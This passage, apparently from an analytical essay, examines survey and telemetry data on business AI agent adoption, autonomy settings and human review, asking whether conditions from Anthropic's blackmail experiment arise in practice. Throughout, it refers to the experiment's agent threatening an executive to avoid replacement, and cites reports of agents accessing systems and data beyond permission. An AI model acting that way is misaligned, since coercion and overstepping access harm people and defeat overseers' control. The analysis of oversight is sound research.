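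Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the biggest reason the surveys' results differ. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, about a quarter of the way to the executives' 78%. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in who answers the surveys. About one in ten Census respondents didn't know whether their firm used AI, and executives may be better informed. Allen suggests that executives may also feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

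The wording of the question also affects the reported adoption rate. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" to one that covers use "in any of its business functions". Allen's growth figures imply that about 9.6% of firms answered yes to the old question in September 2025, compared with about 18% for the new one at the end of the year. Reported use rose by roughly eight points between those dates, compared with 3.9 points in the whole year before the change. The reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing, where people may take "producing goods" quite literally.

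*The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an article by Ramp, which sells expense-management software, argues that the old question missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. This seems right, and an agent that oversees internal email, like Alex in Anthropic's experiment, would probably also have fallen outside "producing goods or services".

Neither version distinguishes agents from other AI, so a firm that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements counts the same as one that has an agent manage its accounts. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that about two thirds used it to help with tasks.

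On the new question, growth has been steady but slow. The Census Bureau put use at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) describes a rise from 18% to 22% in the eight months up to July. Firms evidently don't adopt AI in proportion to what it can do, since use grew by about a fifth in those eight months, while the longest time horizon on METR's chart tripled between November 2025 and May 2026 alone.

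The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so their forecasts can be compared with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Actual growth then exceeded expectations for a while. By the end of 2025, the two nearly matched: a little over 20% of firms expected to be using AI by mid-2026, and just over 21% were. This is a decent record, but it covers only six-month forecasts about AI of any kind.

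### From a pilot to an agent at scale

An early and widely repeated figure for agents comes from a January 2025 poll by Gartner (2025), a technology research and advisory company. Of 3,412 webinar attendees, 19% said their organisation had made significant investments in agentic AI and 42% said it had made conservative ones. Another 8% reported no investment, and the remaining 31% were waiting or unsure. Gartner gave no amounts for "significant" or "conservative", and people who attend a webinar about new technology are presumably keener on it than most. Organisations may also invest in agents without ending up using them, and in the same release Gartner predicted that companies would cancel many of these projects.

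Gartner also complained of "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand chatbots, assistants and older automation software without substantial agentic abilities as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did so. Gartner gave no method for this estimate, so the exact number deserves little trust. But if it was even roughly right, surveys from 2025 overstate the use of agents, because a manager who bought a relabelled chatbot would honestly report using an agent. Such a product couldn't send a threatening email on its own initiative, whatever its model's tendencies.

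These figures depend heavily on who is surveyed. Later in 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 81% of the marketing-technology leaders it surveyed were piloting agents or had fully implemented them. Vendors pitch such products to these leaders, and the 81% combines trials of a single tool with complete rollouts.

*The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), separates the stages of adoption more carefully. Their survey for the consulting firm McKinsey asked how far each organisation had got with agents in each of eleven business functions, from no use through experiments and pilots to scaling. It ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, these came from 97 countries, and 36% of respondents were at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

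Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller ones, the share stayed at 22%. If the 595 respondents from large organisations were a random sample, the margin of error on the 40% would be about four points either way, so the rise is probably real. It came mostly from firms that already had agents. The share of large organisations with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share that were experimenting fell from 25% to 16%.

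These organisations are still scaling agents in only a few functions. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Adding up the figures for all eleven functions gives an average of about three functions per organisation that is scaling agents anywhere. If adoption means scaling an agent in at least one department, the claim that organisations will adopt agents is already true of many large companies, but not yet of most companies.

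McKinsey's definition of an agent also doesn't specify how much human approval the system needs, which is the information most relevant to the dispute. A system must take actions with real effects and be "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Because this describes an ability, a firm can count as scaling agents whether its staff approve every step or none. McKinsey did ask whether organisations had determined how and when a model's outputs need a human in the loop, but a firm could answer yes even if it had decided that they seldom do.

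Many respondents may not know such details. Of the 1,490 who used AI in their own jobs, 72% were executives or senior managers, who presumably know their firm's AI strategy better than the approval settings on a particular agent.

The survey's financial results give some reason to doubt that agents had taken over much work. Only 37% of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, the same share as in 2025, although 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. This is weak evidence, because the question covered AI of every kind and savings can take time to appear in profits. About one in five also said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

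### How little work adoption can mean

Narayanan and Kapoor warn about adoption figures, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These numbers come from the first wave of AI questions in the Real-Time Population Survey.

A rough calculation shows how both numbers can be true. Allen's figures imply that 31% of workers used generative AI on the job in November 2024. If the share was similar that August, the average user in a 40-hour week spent somewhere between 40 minutes and four and a half hours with it:

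$$\frac{0.005 \times 40}{0.31} \approx 0.65 \text{ hours} \qquad \frac{0.035 \times 40}{0.31} \approx 4.5 \text{ hours}$$

The range is wide, but even at its upper end, people use no generative AI in over 96% of all work hours. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a popular comparison between generative AI and the personal computer also ignores hours of use, as well as the high price of a PC. In that comparison, generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. They conclude that generative AI may well have spread more slowly than PCs, depending on the measure, which supports their general case for slow diffusion.

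Later data show the same pattern, with higher rates of use. By November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Among the executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the largest group (35%) used AI for up to an hour a week.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". In four waves of their Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks of the worker's occupation. Workers picked the tasks they did, then those for which they regularly used generative AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers had adopted it, but the share using it did not exceed 70% for any task.

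Clerical and administrative workers, whose jobs are perhaps closest to Alex's, used it less than their tasks would suggest. The researchers think privacy and compliance rules may be limiting their use. They also found that people who have learned to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others, so they expect use to deepen if that pattern reflects learning.

Work hours, however, count only the time a person spends using AI, when that person can usually see what the system is doing. An agent that works through a mailbox overnight adds nothing to anyone's hours, so surveys of workers will tend to miss the unsupervised use that matters most here. None of these surveys directly measures the share of work that agents do, and the best-known number of that kind, Gartner's for 2028, is a prediction.

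### Agents that act without review

In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific. Only 15% were "considering, piloting, or deploying fully autonomous AI agents", which Gartner defined as "goal driven AI tools that do not require human oversight". CIO Dive reports that 75% of respondents in the same survey were piloting or deploying some form of agent. Most were therefore piloting or deploying agents but not considering fully autonomous ones.

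The 15% figure is too high as a count of autonomous agents in use, because it includes firms that were only considering them. But it could be too low for the blackmail scenario, because Gartner's definition is stricter than the scenario requires. If a manager set an agent's tasks and read its logs every evening, the definition would exclude that agent, even though nobody checked its emails before they went out. CIO Dive adds that only 13% of the leaders believed their organisation had the right governance to manage agents, although many firms were already trying them.

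For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners who build agents, between April and November 2025. Eighty-six of those surveyed described a system in production or a pilot. Among the systems for which there was an answer, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it kept the agent inside a sandbox.

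This is good support for Lynch's explanation that agents in 2025 had limited permissions. But the number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to safety. Alex needed only to read a few messages and send one, which takes well under ten steps. Requiring a person to approve the email would have stopped it, and some of the interviewed teams did have agents suggest actions for experts to approve.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed systems depended on human-in-the-loop evaluation, but this figure is not a reliable measure of human review. Only 31 practitioners answered, and the question was about methods that "give you confidence" in the quality of a system's outputs. The human-in-the-loop options included crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, so a firm could select one of these and still let its agent send email unchecked.

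The other result is that 69% of systems retrieved confidential data. The answer option was broader than that ("non-public, confidential, or otherwise federated data"), so an agent that looks things up in a staff handbook might qualify. The result still suggests that access to internal information is normal for agents. Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, an online course and their own networks, and ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

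Companies that sell security or management software produce more alarming numbers. Gravitee, which sells a platform for managing the connections between software systems, polled 750 technology executives in the United Kingdom and the United States. Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’*, reports the company's estimate that about half of three million deployed agents are ungoverned and lack security oversight. Gravitee sells a remedy, and it extrapolated from a small group of executives to millions of agents. An agent without security monitoring may still need a person's approval before it acts. McKinsey and Gartner also have commercial interests, since both sell advice about AI, but Gartner's findings on autonomy and agent washing are unflattering to vendors.

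### Surveys in the coverage of the blackmail study

Journalists began citing surveys in the dispute almost immediately, and they drew opposite conclusions from them. In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* followed its account of the blackmail with a section on why companies were not ready for agents. It cited a report by the outlet's research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence, which described chief operating officers as "far from ready" to deploy agents for high-risk tasks "without human supervision". Readers could take this as reassurance that firms were not about to put an agent like Alex in charge of their email.

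The PYMNTS report offers limited reassurance. It included neither a percentage nor the wording of a question, and the obstacle it cited was inaccurate output. Executives who supervise agents because the agents make mistakes would presumably supervise them less as mistakes become rarer, but a model can become more accurate without becoming less likely to blackmail someone. The executives also may not have considered overseeing email a high-risk task.

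The BBC's *How to stop AI agents going rogue* also opened with the blackmail experiment, then cited surveys to suggest that the danger was approaching. In research by the consultancy Ernst & Young, 48% of technology business leaders said they were already adopting or deploying agentic AI. In a survey of IT professionals by the security vendor SailPoint, 82% said their companies used AI agents, and only 20% of respondents said their agents had never performed an unintended action. Among the companies with agents, 39% said that agents had accessed systems they were not meant to, 33% that agents had accessed inappropriate data, and 23% that agents had revealed access credentials.

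If SailPoint's figures are roughly right, agents often access more than their owners intended, and a survey of company policy would miss this. But SailPoint profits from concern about access, and "unintended" can cover anything from a trivial slip to a serious breach. None of the actions the BBC lists is a threat against a person or an attempt to avoid replacement. The BBC also quoted David Sancho of Trend Micro, another security company, who doubted that human oversight could solve the problem because firms can't add enough people to keep up with agents' workload. The adoption figures next to his argument about the future of human review neither support nor undermine it.

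The two articles are compatible, because chief operating officers may insist on supervision for high-risk tasks while agents elsewhere in the same companies access systems they aren't supposed to.

### Which conditions a survey can detect

Surveys can in principle detect the three conditions that an organisation itself controls: whether agents act without review, whether they have access to sensitive information, and what goal they are assigned. Surveys by Gartner and by Pan and colleagues have covered parts of the first two.

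Surveys also record some threats to an agent's operation. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break the agent's workflow. But no respondent could say whether an agent would learn that it was being replaced, what compromising material it would find in colleagues' email, or whether it would see an honest way to avoid being replaced.

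Even the detectable conditions are hard to combine. Blackmail requires freedom from review and access to sensitive information in the same deployment, but these surveys report the two separately and for different samples. Multiplying Gartner's 15% by the 69% from Pan and colleagues gives about 10%, but this estimate assumes that the two are independent. The true share may be lower if firms that free an agent from review keep it away from sensitive data, or higher if careless firms neglect both precautions. A more useful survey would record whether each agent can both read staff email and send messages that nobody approves.

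It would also need to count agents, because the expected number of coercion cases depends on the number of deployments. McKinsey and the Census Bureau count organisations, so a company with one agent in its IT department adds as much to the total as a company with ten thousand agents across its business.

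## How much autonomy users give agents in practice

Surveys provide little evidence about the third premise of the argument from forecasts, that organisations will give agents autonomy and access to sensitive systems. Model providers have better records because they can see what agents do and, with some gaps, whether a person is involved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses such records. It does not mention the company's blackmail experiment, but it is directly relevant to whether agents can act without review.

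### Two sets of records

One of Anthropic's two sources of data was Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic could follow whole sessions, so it could measure how long the agent worked, which settings users chose and when they interrupted it. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software work.

The other source was Anthropic's API, which thousands of customers use to build Claude into their own products. API traffic covers much more varied work, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. It therefore examined a random sample of 998,481 individual *tool calls*, such as running a command or sending a message.

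Claude read the context around each call and rated the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent was following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. It set no fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one.

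### Most turns are short

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch of work, or *turn*, lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The figure declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. If so, the peak depended on who was using the product and for what, and the three-month doubling is a poor basis for extrapolation.

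Outside data give a similar median. *AI Agent Autonomy*, published in jellyfishresearch, the newsletter of a company that sells analytics to software teams, reports that the median Claude Code turn in spring 2026 lasted about one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. The 94-minute figure includes idle time, and one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. The newsletter also reports that 83% of the longest turns had little human involvement, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But it defines a turn as the time between human inputs, so a long turn will nearly always score low on involvement, even if someone is watching the screen.

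Turn length is an imperfect measure of how much autonomy users grant, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn with the same permissions. An agent can also coerce someone without a long turn or a long time horizon, so it matters more whether anyone has to approve what the agent sends.

### Approving less and interrupting more

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran it on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted it more often as they gained experience, going from 5% of turns to around 9%.

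Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise agents. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, but those who let the agent run step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but both increases could have other causes. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who are comfortable with autonomy may be more likely to become such heavy users, so the average user might never grant agents as much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

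Users interrupted Claude mostly for mundane reasons. The most common, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users interrupted only about one turn in eleven.

*SWE-chat* (2026) offers an independent check on these rates. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes its sample as 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, close to the rate for Anthropic's new users. They pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, correcting the agent once its turn was over. So users often object to what coding agents produce, but mostly after the agent has acted.

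The two datasets differ in how often the agent itself stops. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, agents stopped to ask much less often. This difference matters more for ordinary mistakes than for coercion. An agent that asks when it is unsure can save its user a lot of trouble, but a safeguard that relies on the model deciding to consult someone is weakest when the model's own conduct is the problem.

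### From approving commands to approving plans

Anthropic has since published two further sets of figures. One paper, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt set off about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. The study excludes non-interactive sessions, where nobody is at the keyboard. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they are presumably the least supervised.

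Anthropic's August announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic infers that many people click through permission requests by reflex. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was announcing a feature that removes those requests, and most of the requests were probably harmless anyway. But together with the division of decisions, the gap suggests that people pay attention to the plan and leave the steps to the agent. That is a sensible way to supervise a programmer, but it would not catch blackmail, because an agent would be unlikely to include blackmail in a plan it submitted for approval.

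The August figures also suggest that users grant agents more freedom than their use of full auto-approve indicates. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that operate a computer. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. A user with such a rule could still appear to be approving actions by hand.

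### How a small share becomes a large number

Anthropic could not directly observe the settings of the wider range of agents on its API, so it relied on Claude's assessment of each call. It reports that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

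That last percentage sounds negligible, but in a sample of this size it comes to

$$0.008 \times 998{,}481 \approx 8{,}000$$

irreversible actions. If the share without apparent human involvement were the same for these as for all calls, about 27%, some 2,200 of them would have had nobody in the loop. The true number could be much lower, since people have good reason to keep irreversible steps for themselves. But the sample is only a part of one company's traffic, and each further billion calls at the same rate would contain eight million irreversible actions. Hardly any would be hostile. The figure gives a sense of how many opportunities there are, which belongs to the $N$ and $q$ of the earlier formula and leaves $p$ unknown.

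After the blackmail experiment, Anthropic advised users to require human approval for actions with irreversible consequences. If only one call in 125 is irreversible, requiring approval only for those calls would rarely interrupt anyone, provided that software could identify them reliably.

The figures on human involvement could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. For example, a transcript may include a message that the agent is moderating, written by a person who isn't directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But it also can't see what happens after a call leaves its systems. A customer's software might hold every outgoing email until an employee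 approves it, and the agent would still look unsupervised. Some of the riskiest calls also appear to be security tests rather than real work.

People were less involved in complex work than in simple work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This supports the Singapore Consensus's point that longer chains of actions make step-by-step approval impractical.

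Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. Sampling by call exaggerates that share, because an agent that edits files a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as one that sends a single message. But the concentration matters for the dispute because software is unusually easy to supervise loosely. A programmer can let an agent run for half an hour and then test the result. Nobody can test a sent email that way, so firms may be slower to give agents autonomy over correspondence than over code. Anthropic leaves open whether other industries will follow the same pattern as software.

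### What developers and vendors allow

The 2025 practitioner study by Pan and colleagues suggests much tighter limits. It reports that 68% of systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes (the main text says fewer than ten), but this figure is based on only 60 answers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted agents on purpose, because they couldn't otherwise make them reliable enough. One agent that investigated software failures could write reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Another had only the access rights of the employee using it. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that control will remain central to deployment. But 15 of the 20 teams had agents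 that could work in the background, some in overnight batches, so even an agent that takes few steps may run without anyone watching.

Claude Code's average of ten actions per prompt is not far from a limit of ten steps, so the contrast with Pan and colleagues' sample is smaller than it seems. The main difference is that a development team usually builds the limit into the product in that sample, while a Claude Code user can remove it with one setting.

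Finished products vary widely in their autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It graded autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role, from directing the work (level 1) to only observing it (level 5). Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, while agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5. Some of the browser agents gave users no way to intervene before a task was finished.

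Staufer and colleagues' findings on business software come closest to the blackmail scenario. On six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, a company can set up an agent that starts whenever a new email arrives and finishes its task without human involvement. On another, HubSpot's Breeze, agents ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it. For four of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented way to stop an agent, although these agents run autonomously.

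The index is good evidence that firms can buy agents that can act on email without review. It doesn't measure how many do, because Staufer and colleagues worked from documentation, recorded the most capable version a customer could readily configure, and included only products that could do most of a task independently.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or change something. Tools that let an agent change something rose from 27% of developers' downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Many of these are general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

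Unlike Anthropic, Stein refers to the blackmail simulations. He argues that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency can cause harm. This is close to Lynch's view that limited permissions explain the lack of real cases. The growth in action tools is evidence that one of those limits is loosening. But a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool, and Stein points out that autonomy depends on how people configure an agent, not on its tools. In addition, about 90% of the downloads were for software work and only about 1% for office and administrative work.

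### Personal agents with broad permissions

The agents that individuals install match Lynch's description of 2025 less closely. The best-known is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent released in November 2025, which runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how such agents can work across a user's files, email, calendar and other accounts, which requires the user's login details. They can also extend themselves by installing add-ons written by strangers or changing their own code.

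By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it one of the most popular projects there. Starring a project only bookmarks it, so many of those people may never have run OpenClaw.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts from the end of January to late April 2026. They used a language model to identify which value was at stake in each post and whether the AI agent OpenClaw had met it. Users were mostly satisfied with the agent's independence, with values related to autonomous operation met in 77% of the posts that raised them. In posts where people described supervising the agent, the values at stake were mostly not met.

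People who post about software may not be typical users, and those with a complaint have more reason to post. A model also assigned the labels, and its agreement with human coders varied between categories. So the percentages don't describe OpenClaw users in general. But they are consistent with people being attracted to such an agent for its independence and finding that supervising it works badly. Those people might supervise it less, or stop using it for anything important.

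By default, OpenClaw handles email more cautiously than its reputation suggests. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested it as installed, with a mailbox and a Google account. When new mail arrived, the agent summarised it for the user and never replied, although it could still send mail during other tasks.

### Email agents and "Alex"

One cluster of agents that Anthropic found on its API monitors email and alerts operators to urgent business messages. Its autonomy score of 7.5 was among the highest in the study, and its risk score was only 1.7. The work superficially resembles Alex's job in the experiment. The table compares the two on the scenario's six conditions.

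| Condition | "Alex" in the experiment | Email-monitoring cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act without review | Could send any message unapproved | High autonomy, but the action is alerting a person |
| Sensitive information | All corporate correspondence | Business email, of unknown extent |
| Assigned goal | Serving American interests | Finding urgent messages |
| Threat to its operation | Replacement planned for that day | Unknown |
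| Leverage over a person | An executive's affair | Unknown, though a mailbox could contain some |
| No acceptable alternative | Researchers closed off the honest routes | An operator is there to be alerted |

The cluster clearly matches part of the second condition and perhaps the first. The agents' assigned goal is much narrower than Alex's, and their job is to tell a person what they have found, which is the kind of honest outlet the experimenters had to remove. The data don't show how many of these agents could also email other people. Some agents do send messages with little direction. In a neighbouring cluster, agents that automatically send reminders to meeting participants had an autonomy score of 7.6.

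The low risk score offers limited reassurance because Claude rated only the harm that would follow if the observed call went wrong, and a mistaken alert does little damage. Claude did not rate everything the agent's permissions would allow, or what the model might do under pressure. Alex would presumably have received a similarly low score while reading the company's mail, until the call in which it sent the threat.

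### Deployment overhang or a different kind of supervision

Anthropic's own interpretation has two parts, and each side of the dispute could build on one of them. The part that has attracted more attention is the *deployment overhang*, its term for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in use. If the overhang is large, users could quickly grant agents more autonomy without any better models, simply because they come to trust the ones they have. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promote a similar story; like Anthropic, both companies sell the products that would fill the gap.

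Anthropic gives three reasons to believe that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and habits played a part. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

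None of these establishes how large the overhang is. Jellyfish's newsletter reported that the longest turns jumped in length when Claude Opus 4.7 came out, but they soon returned to about their previous length. Better models alone could explain why staff intervened less and succeeded more. Anthropic cautions that METR's figure, which counts human working time, is not directly comparable to turn length. An agent working at five times human speed would do three and a half hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. The model's horizon at 80% success is 27 minutes, so by that standard the longest turns may already have exceeded what it could handle. So there is probably some overhang for users who can tolerate failure and check the result, but much less for those who can't.

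Anthropic also interprets its findings as showing that experienced users still supervise agents, by monitoring them and stepping in. In smaller studies, many programmers said they wanted to work this way. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) distinguished between planning the work with an agent beforehand and monitoring it in real time. On the basis of its interpretation, Anthropic argues against rules that would require approval of every action, and says regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same replacement for step-by-step approval.

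Being able to intervene only helps people who notice that they should. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent whose output sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible error, such as faulty refund logic. In 23 of 71 such cases, they made only generic checks, either rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. Participants did better in a second round, so people can learn to supervise well. But they were checking a task they understood and knew the agent had just finished. An employee whose agent handles email in the background would have to notice a message they had no reason to expect.

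The evidence for the third premise is strongest in programming, where the danger of coercion is smallest. Many programmers let agents act without approving each step, and they do so more often as they use agents more. There is far less evidence that firms give agents both this freedom and access to other people's correspondence, although products that allow it are on sale.

Auto-approve rates will also be harder to interpret from now on. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in *auto mode* unless someone had already chosen another setting, and most other Claude apps were due to follow from late October. In auto mode, a second AI system, rather than a person, checks each action and blocks those that seem dangerous. Users on auto-approve in Anthropic's February data had usually chosen it, but users may now be in auto mode only because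 they never opened the settings.

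## Commercial reasons to remove human review, and to keep it

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it removed a human check that many users were already skipping. The fourth premise of the argument from forecasts is that competition will push companies generally to remove such checks. This requires that review cost a firm more than it appears to save, and that firms that skip it gain an advantage over those that don't. There is now good evidence that review is costly, at least in software. It is harder to show that competition determines whether firms keep it, and in 2026 some large companies paid to restore checks they had removed.

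### How review becomes the bottleneck

A company can add agents much faster than it can add experienced employees to check their work. Once agents produce more than people can read, the company can slow the agents down, check each piece less carefully, or have software do the checking. Slowing the agents down gives up much of the benefit of using them, and a competitor that chooses either of the other options will finish sooner. Anthropic uses this argument to promote auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

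*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of this process. The paper studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code. Colleagues normally review a pull request before anyone merges it, which is human review in the strict sense. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

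| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Ten months after the announcement, output per active developer was 2.09 times its earlier level. Part of the increase was a company-wide trend. When He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for a factor of about 1.46.

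The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many, and the median length rose from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests that got no human review rose from 11% to 32%, which, with the growth in the total, meant a roughly ninefold increase in their number.

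The usual warning signs hardly changed. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, because these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet. A steady merge rate is also weak evidence of quality once the reviewers who decide what to merge have become more lenient. Still, a manager who saw output double with no visible decline in quality might reasonably conclude that much of the old review had been a waste of time.

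The study is weaker evidence that competition was responsible. The immediate pressure came from an internal target for the number of merged pull requests. Anything that sped up merging helped to meet the target, and losing review didn't count against it. Companies may set such targets because they fear rivals, but He and colleagues don't test that. They also studied an unusually favourable case, a company with no limits on AI spending and many new code repositories.

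Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments than those from people. Agents' pull requests may merge faster only because agents get smaller and simpler jobs. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

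Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code with fewer human review comments per line, and the rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. This measure is less informative than He and colleagues' counts of reviews, because comments per line would fall if agents wrote long, routine code, even if reviewers read all of it.

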